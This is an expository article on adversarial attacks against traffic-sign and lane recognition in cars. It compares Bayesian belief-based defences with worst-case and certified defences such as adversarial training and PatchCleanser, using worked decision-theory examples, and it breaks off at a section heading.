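# Belief-based and worst-case defences against adversarial attacks on traffic-sign and lane recognition

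## How cars read signs and lanes, and the two ways to defend them

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen and software that finds traffic signs and lane markings in its images. Some cars only show the result on the dashboard, while others use it to brake or steer. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of camera-based sign recognition in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that 86.3% of model-year 2023 vehicles there came with lane keeping assist, which steers a drifting car back between the markings.

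Cars recognise signs and lanes using neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable settings. Engineers tune these settings on labelled example images until the outputs are mostly right. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the scene, such as stickers on a stop sign or a stain-like pattern on the asphalt, that causes the network to make a mistake that a human driver would not.

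There are two broad ways to defend a car against tampered signs and lane markings. A belief-based policy keeps a probability for each thing that might be on the road, including the chance of tampering, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. A worst-case defence is built so that the system's answer stays correct under every attack in a set that engineers specify, however unlikely each may be. How well either works depends a good deal on how the car turns a camera image into an action such as braking.

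### From picture to brake and steering wheel

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) stress the difference between a classifier and a detector in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. A classifier receives a picture that consists mostly of one object and returns a label, such as "stop", "yield" or "speed limit 45". A detector receives the whole street scene, draws boxes around the relevant objects, and labels each box. A car needs a detector because its camera captures whole scenes, not cropped signs. In the detectors that Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) attacked in *Seeing isn't Believing*, each box has a box confidence (a score for whether it contains any object at all) and a probability for each class of object. If either falls below a threshold, the detector does not report the sign to the rest of the software.

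A car rarely acts on a single detection. A tracker links detections across frames, usually with a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object should appear next and corrects the prediction with the new detection. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives typical settings for a camera with 30 frames a second, under which the tracker starts to follow an object after 6 frames of steady detection and drops it after 60 frames without one. An attack that only hides an already tracked stop sign must therefore succeed for two seconds without a break, and by the paper's analysis even a 98% success rate per frame is not enough. A sign that is not yet tracked is an easier target, because on these settings the attack needs to spoil only one frame in every six. The tracker's memory can also help the attacker. When Jia and colleagues made the detector output a false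 box shifted slightly to one side in video clips, two or three such frames were enough on average to send the track off in the wrong direction.

Production cars seem to have another kind of memory. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign until the car has passed it, however long that takes. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the camera could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign only has to work for a single moment.

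Lane recognition works differently from sign recognition because its output is a shape, not a label. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) describe the typical design in *Dirty Road Can Attack*. The software crops the image to the road surface, a network marks points along the lane lines, and a curve-fitting step joins them up. A controller then sets a desired path midway between the left and right curves and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. In the production system they studied, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds.

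That limit makes single errors almost harmless. If an attack corrupts one frame so badly that the controller commands 90° of steering, the angle can change by only 1.25° before the next frame arrives, and at 45 mph the car moves sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres in that time. An attacker therefore needs many bad frames in a row. Each one alters the next, because when the car drifts right, the camera records a piece of road further to the right, so anyone designing a pattern for the asphalt has to calculate the car's motion along with the picture.

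Both descriptions are simplified, and they fit newer systems less well. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model in production use, into a single trained policy that goes from camera input to driving. A rule-based layer still controls the car's speed, using the model's estimate of the vehicle ahead. Such a system may have no separate lane curve for an engineer to inspect.

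### What an attacker can do

An adversarial patch is a printed or projected region whose pixels somebody has chosen to make a recognition model err. Hamon and Junklewitz, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a 2023 study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, represent it as a mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the attacker may change the picture and a 0 everywhere else. For a sticker on a stop sign, the 1s cover only the sticker. A spoofed input is a false object or signal that somebody presents to a sensor. Sato and colleagues mention that researchers at the Chinese company Tencent put white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines and got Tesla's Autopilot to follow them. A projected sign or a forged satellite position would also count as a spoofed input.

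Zhao and colleagues sort attacks on detectors by their effect. A hiding attack makes a real sign go undetected, so the car may drive straight through a junction. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign that is not there, so the car may brake on an open road. An attack counts as an appearing attack only if people do not see a sign there either, because a good copy of a stop sign on a pole would fool them too. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested this with human viewers. The study's own generated pattern was mistaken for a normal sign by 21% of them. A rival pattern containing the word STOP was mistaken for one by 68%, so it generally did not count as an appearing attack.

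A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and know. For a sign, it might allow one patch of a given size, anywhere on the sign, and nothing else. Sato and colleagues assume a "white-box" attacker, meaning one who knows the car's software in full. This attacker has also bought or rented the victim's car model and filmed the target road beforehand, but prints only in shades of grey and leaves the real lane lines as they were. Wang and colleagues assume a "black-box" attacker, who designs the pattern on publicly available models and hopes it also works on the closed software in the car. An attack's success under one of these assumptions is weak evidence about how it would do under the other.

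An adaptive attack targets the whole defended system, not just the model inside it. If a car checks every sign for sharp-edged stickers, an adaptive attacker prints stickers with soft edges. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes an attacker who knows the defence strategy and designs around it. A defence that has been evaluated only against attacks designed for the undefended model remains largely untested.

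### The sticker experiment

Road signs became the standard example through an experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), presented at a conference in 2018. They trained a classifier on 17 kinds of American sign (it reached 91% accuracy on its test set) and ran a computer search for black and white shapes that would make it label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". The search averaged over many distances and angles so that the pattern would still work as the viewpoint moved, and it penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They stuck the printed shapes on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the attacker's label every time from 15 fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the sampled frames in video from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. The attacker alters only the sign and never touches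 the car. But the researchers cropped the sign out of each picture themselves before classification, and they attacked classifiers they had built, not a detector or a production car.

Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the pictures and videos from the experiment, and both found the altered stop signs about as well as the clean ones. They suspected that the attack had worked in the experiment because the signs were closely cropped. A detector places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern reaches the labelling step shifted and rescaled, which may be enough to make it fail. They did not claim that detectors were immune, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) soon reported posters and stickers that made a detector miss a stop sign, and other stickers that made it detect stop signs where there were none. These well-known early results are narrow in scope. According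 to *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, several of them concerned the stop-sign class of general-purpose object detectors, in one case only in a stationary laboratory setting.

### Acting on a belief, or guaranteeing an answer

Suppose a car's map shows a stop sign at a junction, but its camera reads "Speed Limit 80". The posterior, or belief, is the probability the system assigns to each state of the road after combining prior knowledge (the map) with sensor data (the camera reading).

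Some invented numbers show what the chance of attack does to it. Say that at 1 junction in 1,000 the map is wrong and a real 80 sign stands there, which the camera reads correctly 95% of the time. Say that a clean stop sign comes out as an 80 sign once in 10,000 times. On these figures the posterior for a stop sign is about 10%. Now add an attack prior, which is the probability, before anyone looks at the image, that somebody has tampered with the sign. Let it be 1 in 1,000, and let a tampered stop sign come out as an 80 sign 80% of the time. Then

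$$P(\text{stop sign} \mid \text{camera reports 80}) \approx \frac{0.0001 + 0.0008}{0.0001 + 0.0008 + 0.00095} \approx 0.49$$

and driving on at speed looks like a much worse idea. With an attack prior of 1 in 100,000 the figure drops back to about 10%. So a lot hangs on a number that hardly anybody can supply. Hamon and Junklewitz call the likelihood of attacks on traffic signs hard to estimate, and note that models of the attacker's motives and costs lack empirical backing.

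Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, work the idea out in general. They treat the observed image $x'$ as the possible product of an attack on some original $x$, give each possible original a probability, and average the answer over them:

$$p(y \mid x') = \int p(y \mid x)\, p(x \mid x')\, dx$$

where $y$ is the label. What to do with the result, given the costs of braking and of not braking, is a question for decision theory.

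The worst-case designer needs no attack prior. He or she fixes a threat model and wants the correct label under everything in it. Yan and Yin describe two methods that differ a good deal in what they deliver. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging permitted change to each training image and trains the network on the result:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

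Here $\theta$ stands for the network's settings, $L$ for its error, and $\epsilon$ for how far each pixel may change. Adversarial training aims at the worst case but proves nothing, since the search can miss the worst attack. A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no attack in the set changes the answer, though for some methods the guarantee holds only with high probability.

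A worst-case defence protects only against the set of attacks its designer specifies. Hamon and Junklewitz relay the criticism that the usual set in this literature, small changes to pixel values, has limited use for real security problems. A sticker, for example, changes a few pixels by a lot. The worst-case designer therefore has to guess which attacks are possible, much as the belief-based designer has to guess how probable an attack is.

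### Why the network's own probability is not enough

A network already prints a probability next to each label, and it is tempting to use that as the belief. The number usually comes from a formula called softmax, which turns the raw scores $f_1, \dots, f_k$ for $k$ labels into

$$p_j = \frac{e^{f_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{f_i}}$$

This makes the numbers positive and makes them add up to one, but it does not ensure that labels given 0.99 are right 99 times out of 100. The list of labels normally has no entry for a sign that someone has stuck something on. Training also relies on later images resembling the training images, and an attacker deliberately makes them differ.

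Eykholt and colleagues give a clear example in their results for a second classifier. From straight ahead at 25, 30 and 40 feet, it labelled the stickered stop sign "Speed Limit 80" with a probability of 0.99. The second most likely label was another speed limit, at 0.002 or less, so "Stop" got no more than that. Even if running a stop sign were a hundred times worse than a needless stop, driving on would still have had the lower expected harm under these probabilities. From two positions slightly to the side, the same classifier correctly chose "Stop", with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.90. Such disagreement between frames is a useful clue to tampering, but it cannot be detected from any single probability.

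Production cars provide a rough parallel. Yang and colleagues compared the "lane detected" display in 13 car models with an independent vision system and with the driver's steering, over 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving. They estimate that the display showed "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive. The study involved no attacker, a dashboard symbol is much cruder than a network's internal probability, and the estimate comes from a statistical model without ground truth. Still, the result is a reason to check a system's self-reports against something outside the system.

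A single probability also combines three kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the road remains even with a perfect model, as when a branch covers half the sign and the visible half fits two different signs. Driving closer usually resolves it. Uncertainty about the model is doubt about the network's parameters, which engineers fitted to a limited number of pictures. It appears when the car meets a rare foreign sign, and more training data reduces it. Uncertainty about the attacker concerns whether anyone has altered the sign, what they wanted, and what they believed about the car's software, and more pictures of clean signs don't reduce it.

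Gallego and colleagues represent the three kinds of uncertainty separately in their formulas. They express uncertainty about the road as the probability of a label given the image and fixed settings, uncertainty about the model as a probability distribution over those settings, and uncertainty about the attacker as further distributions over the attacker's aims and beliefs. The separation matters because a method can handle one kind well and ignore another. A network might estimate its model uncertainty quite accurately and still fail if the attacker has found a pattern for which all plausible settings give the same wrong label.

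### The kinds of evidence

Theory can show which decision rule is best for any car under given assumptions, but it can't show how often people put stickers on signs.

Proofs on test images yield a certified accuracy, the share of images for which the correct answer provably survives every attack in the threat model. This guarantee covers only those images and attacks, and it applies to the label, not to the car's response, such as braking. Laboratory attacks yield an attacked accuracy, the share of images answered correctly under the attacks researchers tried, and a better attack can always lower it. Attacks that succeed in the laboratory can also be less effective under different conditions. Hamon and Junklewitz rebuilt a published patch attack on a sign classifier, and its success rate fell from the reported 78% to 55% when they used different simulated viewing conditions.

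Simulated drives include collisions, braking and the safety margin, which still images lack. The safety margin is the distance, time or braking capacity that a car keeps in reserve in case its perception is wrong. Simulation results are only as reliable as the simulator's physics and images. Tests on production cars avoid that problem, but researchers cannot look inside the software and can afford to test only a few cars and signs. Wang and colleagues saw no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source model and car, but a car that resists patterns made for other models may still fail against a pattern made for its own model.

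Safety standards and approval rules are a different kind of evidence. They specify what a manufacturer has to demonstrate and how an authority judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures. Only tests can show whether an approved car would stop at a stop sign with stickers on it.

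## What decision theory says about beliefs and worst cases

Decision theory is the mathematics of choosing an action when the state of the world is uncertain, and both ways of defending a car are old rules in it. They start from a loss $L(a,s)$, a number for how bad action $a$ is when the road is in state $s$. Take a car coming up to a junction, and say that a needless stop costs 1, running a stop sign costs 99, and the right action costs nothing. Given a camera output $x$, a belief-based policy picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior:

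$$a^*(x) = \arg\min_a \sum_s L(a,s)\, p(s \mid x)$$

The expected loss is $1 - P(\text{stop sign})$ for braking and $99 \times P(\text{stop sign})$ for driving on, so braking is right whenever the probability of a stop sign exceeds 0.01. This threshold depends only on the losses, not on attacks.

Statisticians call the worst-case rule minimax. It compares whole decision rules $d$, each of which fixes an action for every possible camera output, and picks the one whose expected loss is smallest in the state where it does worst:

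$$d^* = \arg\min_d \max_s\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(d(x), s) \mid s\big]$$

Adversarial training combines the two rules by minimising a network's average error under the most damaging permitted change to each image. It considers the worst case over attacks but takes an ordinary average over scenes, so a rare kind of junction counts for little, as it does in a belief-based policy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, traced objectives of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

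If the maximum error is small for an image, no permitted attack on that image succeeds, but the maximum is hard to find. Mądry and colleagues searched for it by starting at a random permitted change, repeatedly nudging the pixels in the direction that increases the error, and moving back into the permitted set whenever a step left it. They ran this search from 100,000 random starts on each of five images, and the final errors clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that similar searches would not find much worse attacks, though they admitted that isolated worse ones might exist. Under attack, their best networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of images in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs.

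### A stop sign in a single frame

Some more invented numbers show when the two rules disagree. Suppose the classifier outputs "no stop sign" for 2% of untouched stop signs, 95% of attacked ones and 99% of places that have no stop sign. Write $\pi$ for the map prior, meaning the probability of a stop sign at this spot according to the map, and $\alpha$ for the attack prior, here the probability that somebody has tampered with the sign if there is one. After the output "no stop sign" the posterior is

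$$P(\text{stop sign} \mid \text{output}) = \frac{\pi\,[0.02(1-\alpha) + 0.95\alpha]}{\pi\,[0.02(1-\alpha) + 0.95\alpha] + 0.99(1-\pi)}$$

| Map prior | Attack prior | Posterior for a stop sign | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | Drive on |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.01 | Tie |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.048 | Brake |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.15 | Brake |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | Brake |

Where the map gives a stop sign only a 5% chance, the car's action changes once the attack prior reaches about 18%. An engineer who puts the prior at 0.01% would have to be wrong by a factor of about 1,800 before the action changed. A rough figure will therefore often do, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can supply the number. The car will still drive straight past an attacked stop sign at such a place, and the policy allows this because only about 5 such places in a million have one.

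When the map prior is 90%, the car brakes whatever the attack prior is, so the protection comes from the map. On these figures, the attack prior affects the decision only when the map prior is between about 1% and 33%. Below that range the car drives on even if every stop sign has stickers on it, and above it the car brakes even if none do.

### The belief inside a worst-case rule

A designer who distrusts the map as well as the camera can apply the full minimax rule to this junction. The possible states are no stop sign, an untouched stop sign and an attacked one. Driving on after every "no stop sign" output has an expected loss of 94 at an attacked sign (95% of 99), while braking every time has a loss of 1 wherever there is no sign. If the car may choose at random, the minimax rule is to brake after 98.9% of "no stop sign" outputs and whenever the classifier reports a stop sign. The expected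 loss is then 0.99 at a place with no sign, 0.99 at an attacked sign, and much less at an untouched one. Buyers would reject a car that brakes almost every time there is no stop sign.

The same rule is optimal for someone who believes that 1 place in 96 has a stop sign and that someone has attacked every one of those signs. Under that prior, the posterior probability of a stop sign after a reading of "no stop sign" is exactly 0.01. Braking and driving on then have the same expected loss, and no other rule does better on average. Statisticians call this the least favourable prior because the lowest achievable expected loss is higher under it than under any other prior. A belief that stop signs are common would be more alarming, but the expected loss would be lower because the car could brake and usually be right.

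The general result is a textbook theorem by Lehmann and Casella, which *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) applies to a problem in genetics. Let $d_\Lambda$ be the rule that minimises expected loss under a prior $\Lambda$, let $R(s, d)$ be the expected loss of rule $d$ in state $s$, and let $r(\Lambda, d)$ be its average over the prior. If

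$$r(\Lambda, d_\Lambda) = \max_s R(s, d_\Lambda)$$

then $d_\Lambda$ is minimax and $\Lambda$ is least favourable. At the junction both sides equal 0.99.

Deriving a prior from a minimax rule requires more assumptions. According to *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022), a minimax rule is optimal for the least favourable prior if such a prior exists and the minimax theorem holds, which roughly means that it doesn't matter whether the decision-maker or the opponent commits first. Either condition can fail. Both hold when there are finitely many states, outputs and actions and the car may randomise, but a neural network that gives one fixed answer per image does not randomise. The paper shows that a minimax rule with a finite worst-case loss is still optimal for a "nonstandard" prior, which may contain infinitely small probabilities, but nobody could estimate such a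 prior from road data.

Between one prior and all of them there is a compromise, gamma-minimax, which guards against a chosen set $\Gamma$ of priors:

$$d_\Gamma = \arg\min_d \max_{\Lambda \in \Gamma} r(\Lambda, d)$$

This rule is the belief-based rule when the set contains a single prior and minimax when it contains every possible prior, as *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) both set out. Suppose the junction's map prior is fixed at 0.05 and the engineers will say only that the attack prior lies somewhere between 0 and 1%. Only the top of the range matters, because more attacks increase the expected loss from driving on but don't change the expected loss from braking. The car drives on if the range ends below 18% and brakes if it extends above that. The engineers therefore have to defend only an upper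 bound, which is easier than defending an exact figure.

Adversarial training fits this scheme too. It averages over scenes, which fixes one belief about roads, and takes the maximum over attacks, which allows every belief about which permitted attack comes with which scene. In these terms, it differs from a belief-based policy mainly by guarding against a wider set of attack priors, and a designer can choose a set between the two.

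With gamma-minimax, though not with a single prior, the best plan before the data arrive can differ from the best action afterwards (*Partially Identified Ambiguity*, 2026). This happens at the junction, in a very small way, if the attack prior may be anything up to 18.4% and the car cannot randomise. The best advance plan is to brake after "no stop sign". But a car that recalculates its worst cases after seeing that output drives on, because the worst case for braking now comes from the bottom of the prior's range and the worst case for driving on comes from the top. Engineers who choose gamma-minimax have to decide which of these calculations the car performs.

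### Modelling the attacker's choice

The analysis so far treats the attack prior as a given number, but attackers respond to what the defender does. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) argues more generally that conventional risk analysis cannot model the strategic thinking of an intelligent opponent. Adversarial risk analysis tries to derive the attack prior from a model of the attacker. It builds on a Bayesian approach to games that goes back to *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982), which examines what happens to game theory if players simply assign probabilities to each other's behaviour.

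Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe the procedure. The analyst writes down the attacker's decision problem: what he gains from each outcome, what an attack costs him, and how likely he thinks it is to work. She doesn't know these quantities, so she gives each a probability distribution. A computer then draws $K$ sets of values, works out the best attack $A_k^*$ for each set, and counts:

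$$\hat{p}(a) = \frac{\#\{k : A_k^* = a\}}{K}$$

The analyst uses these probabilities to pick the defence with the lowest expected loss. For a stop sign, an attack prior of 0.0001 would mean that 1 simulated person in 10,000 found tampering worth the trouble. Banks and colleagues call the attacker's choice the hardest quantity to obtain. His choice depends on what he expects the car to do, which depends on what he thinks its designers expect of him, and so on. In practice, the analyst stops at the level where she runs out of information and uses a deliberately vague distribution there.

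Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, built a spam filter this way. When a message $x'$ arrives, the filter considers every original message $x$ that a spammer could have turned into $x'$, and declares spam if

$$\sum_{x} p(\text{attack turns } x \text{ into } x' \mid x, \text{spam})\; p(x \mid \text{spam}) > t$$

where the threshold $t$ combines the costs of the two kinds of error with the probability that an innocent sender wrote $x'$. They tested it on 4,601 emails, with a simulated spammer who could add one innocuous word to each message. In a comparable test by Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, such an attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary filter from 89% to 76%. The filter with an attacker model stayed above 90%, and even beat the ordinary filter's result on untampered mail. It had a generous start, since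 the simulated spammer's preferences matched the averages of the distributions that the researchers had given the filter.

A malware-detection experiment by Gallego and colleagues separates the benefit of modelling the attacker from that of merely allowing for tampering. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 68% on untampered files to 52% when an attacker could change one feature per file. A defence that treated all possible originals one change away as equally likely also got 52%. With an explicit model of the attacker, accuracy was 66%.

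These files have 76 yes-or-no features. A camera image has vastly more possible originals, so Gallego and colleagues consider the calculation infeasible for images. For handwritten digits, they moved the attacker model into training, where the computer samples from a range of plausible attacks for each example. They reported substantially better robustness under two kinds of attack, though handwritten digits are very different from street scenes. They interpret the simplest form of adversarial training as certainty about one particular attack, whereas their method allows for uncertainty about which attack will occur.

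### Common knowledge, and attackers who exploit a wrong prior

Researchers developed adversarial risk analysis because they were dissatisfied with game theory. A Nash equilibrium, a standard game-theoretic solution, is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. To calculate one, the analyst normally assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that the other knows. Naveiro and colleagues call this unrealistic in security, where attackers hide their aims. Another version of game theory allows for several types of opponent but assumes that both sides assign the same probabilities to those types, which Banks and colleagues find no more plausible. They also object that game theory tends to give pessimistic and expensive answers because it assumes an opponent who does the most damage possible. They concede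 that none of their objections is decisive.

An early reply to Kadane and Larkey, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argues that they ignore useful information, because if both players are rational and expect each other to be, that should constrain what either believes. This objection has some force when the attacker is sophisticated and has studied the car's software, but less when the attackers are teenagers using tape.

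The common-knowledge complaint also does not apply to worst-case defences, which need a list of what the attacker can do but no knowledge of what he wants. If the rule holds against everything on the list, it holds against attackers with any motive. The charge of pessimism does apply to worst-case defences, and the minimax car that brakes at nearly every junction is an extreme example.

Naveiro and colleagues tested their filter when its model of the attacker was wrong. They varied the spammer's estimate of his chances of being caught so that it no longer matched the filter's assumption, and accuracy stayed above 87%. The corresponding game-theoretic filter, which assumed a single value for this estimate, did about as well when that value was nearly right and worse when it was far off. But the test covered only random errors in one quantity, whereas a real attacker can look for the error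 that helps him most.

Two papers study deception in games where the defender commits to a strategy before the attacker acts. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), an attacker who knows that the defender is learning about him imitates a different type of attacker. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) proves that the attacker's best deception is to make the defender play her maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result, which she could have worked out without learning anything about him. In this model, deception removes the benefit of having beliefs about the attacker but leaves the defender with her worst-case guarantee.

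A car with a fixed and wrong attack prior has no such floor. The earlier junction with a map prior of 0.05 is an example. Attackers can leave signs alone for a year, which keeps the estimated attack prior at 0.0001, and then hide one sign at a spot the map covers poorly. Or they can put stickers on a fifth of the stop signs in one town. If the cars there learn from this, their attack prior rises above 18% and they start braking at places with no sign.

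One way to limit the damage is to trust the belief only partly. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) studies mixtures of a safe strategy and the best response to the player's beliefs about the opponent. It describes a trade-off between the gain when the beliefs are right and the loss when they are as wrong as possible. The junction shows a simple version of this trade-off, with a map prior of 0.05 and an attack prior of 0.0001. Driving on after every "no stop sign" output has an average loss of 0.11 per place and a loss of 94 at an attacked sign. Braking after a random half of these outputs raises the average loss to 0.53 and lowers the loss at an attacked sign to 47. Braking after all of them raises the average loss to 0.95 and lowers the loss at an attacked sign to 0. With these losses, even modest protection requires a lot of needless braking.

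### Ten frames that share one cause

A car sees a sign many times as it approaches, and more frames ought to mean better knowledge. Take the junction with a map prior of 0.9 and an attack prior of 0.0001, where the car brakes after one "no stop sign" output. Now let the classifier give that output ten times in a row, which takes a third of a second at 30 frames a second. If the software treats the frames as independent, the odds of a stop sign become

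$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\left(\frac{0.9999 \times 0.02 + 0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.99}\right)^{10} \approx 10^{-16}$$

(For numbers this small, odds and probabilities are practically the same.) The calculation contains an absurd assumption. It draws afresh for every frame whether somebody has attacked the sign, as if the stickers could come and go thirty times a second. In reality a sign with stickers on it in one frame has them in the next. With one attack variable for the whole approach, the odds are

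$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.9999 \times 0.02^{10} + 0.0001 \times 0.95^{10}}{0.99^{10}} \approx 0.0006$$

The two answers differ by a factor of more than a trillion, even though every single-frame error rate is the same. With the shared variable, it soon becomes very unlikely that an untouched sign was missed by chance in every frame, so almost all of the remaining probability of a stop sign comes from the case where the sign was attacked. That probability then falls by only about 4% with each further frame.

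Even so, 0.0006 is below the threshold of 0.01, so the car drives on under both calculations, and does so from the second frame. The corrected model changes the action only if the attack prior is above about 0.0017, or 1 in 590. With an attack prior of 1 in 100, for example, the shared-variable model gives a posterior of about 0.06 and the car brakes, while the independent model still gives practically zero.

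Ordinary errors can also be shared across frames, and here they matter more than the attack. The corrected formula still treats misses of untouched signs as independent, but a branch in front of a sign, or low sun behind it, spoils many frames together. If half of the 2% misses come from signs that the classifier cannot recognise in any frame, then ten outputs of "no stop sign" leave a posterior probability of about 0.09 that a stop sign is present, and the car brakes, even with the attack prior still at 0.0001. A designer who models such failures properly gets some protection against stickers without estimating anything about attackers.

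Correlated errors are the weak point of belief updating because they compound with each frame. A map prior enters the calculation once, so if its odds are wrong by a factor of 100, the posterior odds are wrong by the same factor. But each "no stop sign" output divides the odds of a stop sign by about 50. If ten frames carry only as much information as one, the software has divided by 50 nine times too many, and no sensible prior can correct an error that large.

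An attacker is also best placed to break the independence assumption. Rios Insua and colleagues note that machine learning normally relies on independent examples drawn from the same source in training and in use, and that an adversary who modifies the data undermines this. Physical attacks on signs do so deliberately. Eykholt and colleagues optimised their stickers over many distances and angles so that the same mistake would recur throughout a car's approach. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) reviews work in which networks that remember earlier observations are more robust. It explains that a sequence limits the effect of a disturbance in a single frame. A sticker, however, disturbs the whole sequence. Production cars retain a sign once they have detected it, which helps if they recognise it correctly in at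 least one frame.

An engineer can measure how errors from branches or low sun cluster on ordinary drives and build that into the model. Those measurements don't cover a pattern designed later to fool the camera from every distance, so the correlation between errors under attack remains a guess, much like the attack prior. Evidence with a different cause of error is more useful than further frames, and one example is a map, which doesn't change when somebody puts tape on the sign.

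## Proofs of robustness, tested on traffic-sign images

Where a belief-based policy needs estimates, a certified defence needs a proof. Researchers call the proof for a single picture a certificate. Write $x$ for a clean picture of a sign, $y$ for its correct label, $D$ for the defended classifier, and $A(x)$ for all the pictures that an attacker could make out of $x$ under the threat model. The certificate is the statement

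$$D(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x)$$

$A(x)$ usually contains every picture that differs from $x$ only inside one square of a given size, with any position and any content. Nobody could establish robustness to all these pictures by testing, because a colour patch of 5 by 5 pixels consists of 75 numbers with 256 possible values each, which makes more than $10^{180}$ patches for every position.

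Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) compared proofs with tests in *PatchCleanser*, the paper that introduced the defence of that name. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 kinds of object. The defended network classified 77.2% correctly under an attack that ran 100 search steps at one random position, and 69.9% under an attack that ran 200 steps at each of ten positions. The certified accuracy was 63.6%, and no attack within the threat model can reduce accuracy below that, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

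### How PatchCleanser works

If a blank square, or mask, covers the whole patch, the attack can't affect the network's label. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser tries masks all over the picture. It must then determine which of the resulting labels came from a picture with the patch fully hidden.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied the method to German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. Their smaller pictures are 32 pixels wide and the patch is 5 pixels wide. Along each side of the picture there are six mask positions, starting at pixels 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23, and each mask is 9 pixels wide. A patch that starts at pixel 12 occupies pixels 12 to 16, so it fits inside the mask that covers pixels 10 to 18. The same check works for all 28 places where a patch can start. In general, masks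 spaced $s$ pixels apart must have a width of at least

$$m = p + s - 1$$

to hide any patch of width $p$, which here gives $5 + 5 - 1 = 9$. Six positions across and six down make 36 masks.

PatchCleanser classifies the incoming picture 36 times, once under each mask, and then follows three rules.

1. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes the most common label as the majority and examines each mask that gave a different one. It leaves that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classifies the picture again. If every result matches the label from the first mask alone, it returns that label.
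3. If no dissenting label passes this check, it returns the majority label.

For example, a patch on a 100 speed-limit sign might make the network output 120. Most of the 36 masks miss the patch and still give 120, while one that hides it gives 100. Adding a second mask to that one doesn't change the label, because the patch is already hidden, so the defence returns 100. If another mask misses the patch but gives 80, one of the second masks will hide the patch and change the label to 100, so the defence discards the 80.

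### Why agreement on the clean picture is enough

The example assumed that the network still recognises the sign with one or two masks on it. The proof requires this for the clean picture under every single mask and every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are $36 \times 37 / 2 = 666$ such combinations. If the network $f$ gives the correct label for all 666, PatchCleanser returns the correct label for every patched version of the picture.

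The reason is that a mask $m$ which hides the whole patch makes the attacked picture $x'$ and the clean picture $x$ identical, pixel for pixel. With $\odot$ for "covered by", any second mask $m'$ then gives

$$f(x' \odot m \odot m') = f(x \odot m \odot m') = y$$

The defence can return a label in three ways, and none of them can give a wrong label. The masks cannot all agree on a wrong label, since at least one of the 36 hides the patch and gives $y$. A wrong dissenting label fails the check with second masks, because one of those masks hides the patch and gives $y$. The defence cannot return a wrong majority label either, because the mask that hides the patch would then be a dissenter with the label $y$, all its second masks would confirm $y$, and the defence would already have returned it.

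This argument holds for any network design and whatever the attacker prints. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a picture that fails one of the 666 checks may still be safe. Checking the condition also requires a clean picture and its true label, which are available in a test set but not on the road.

### Speed limits with their digits hidden

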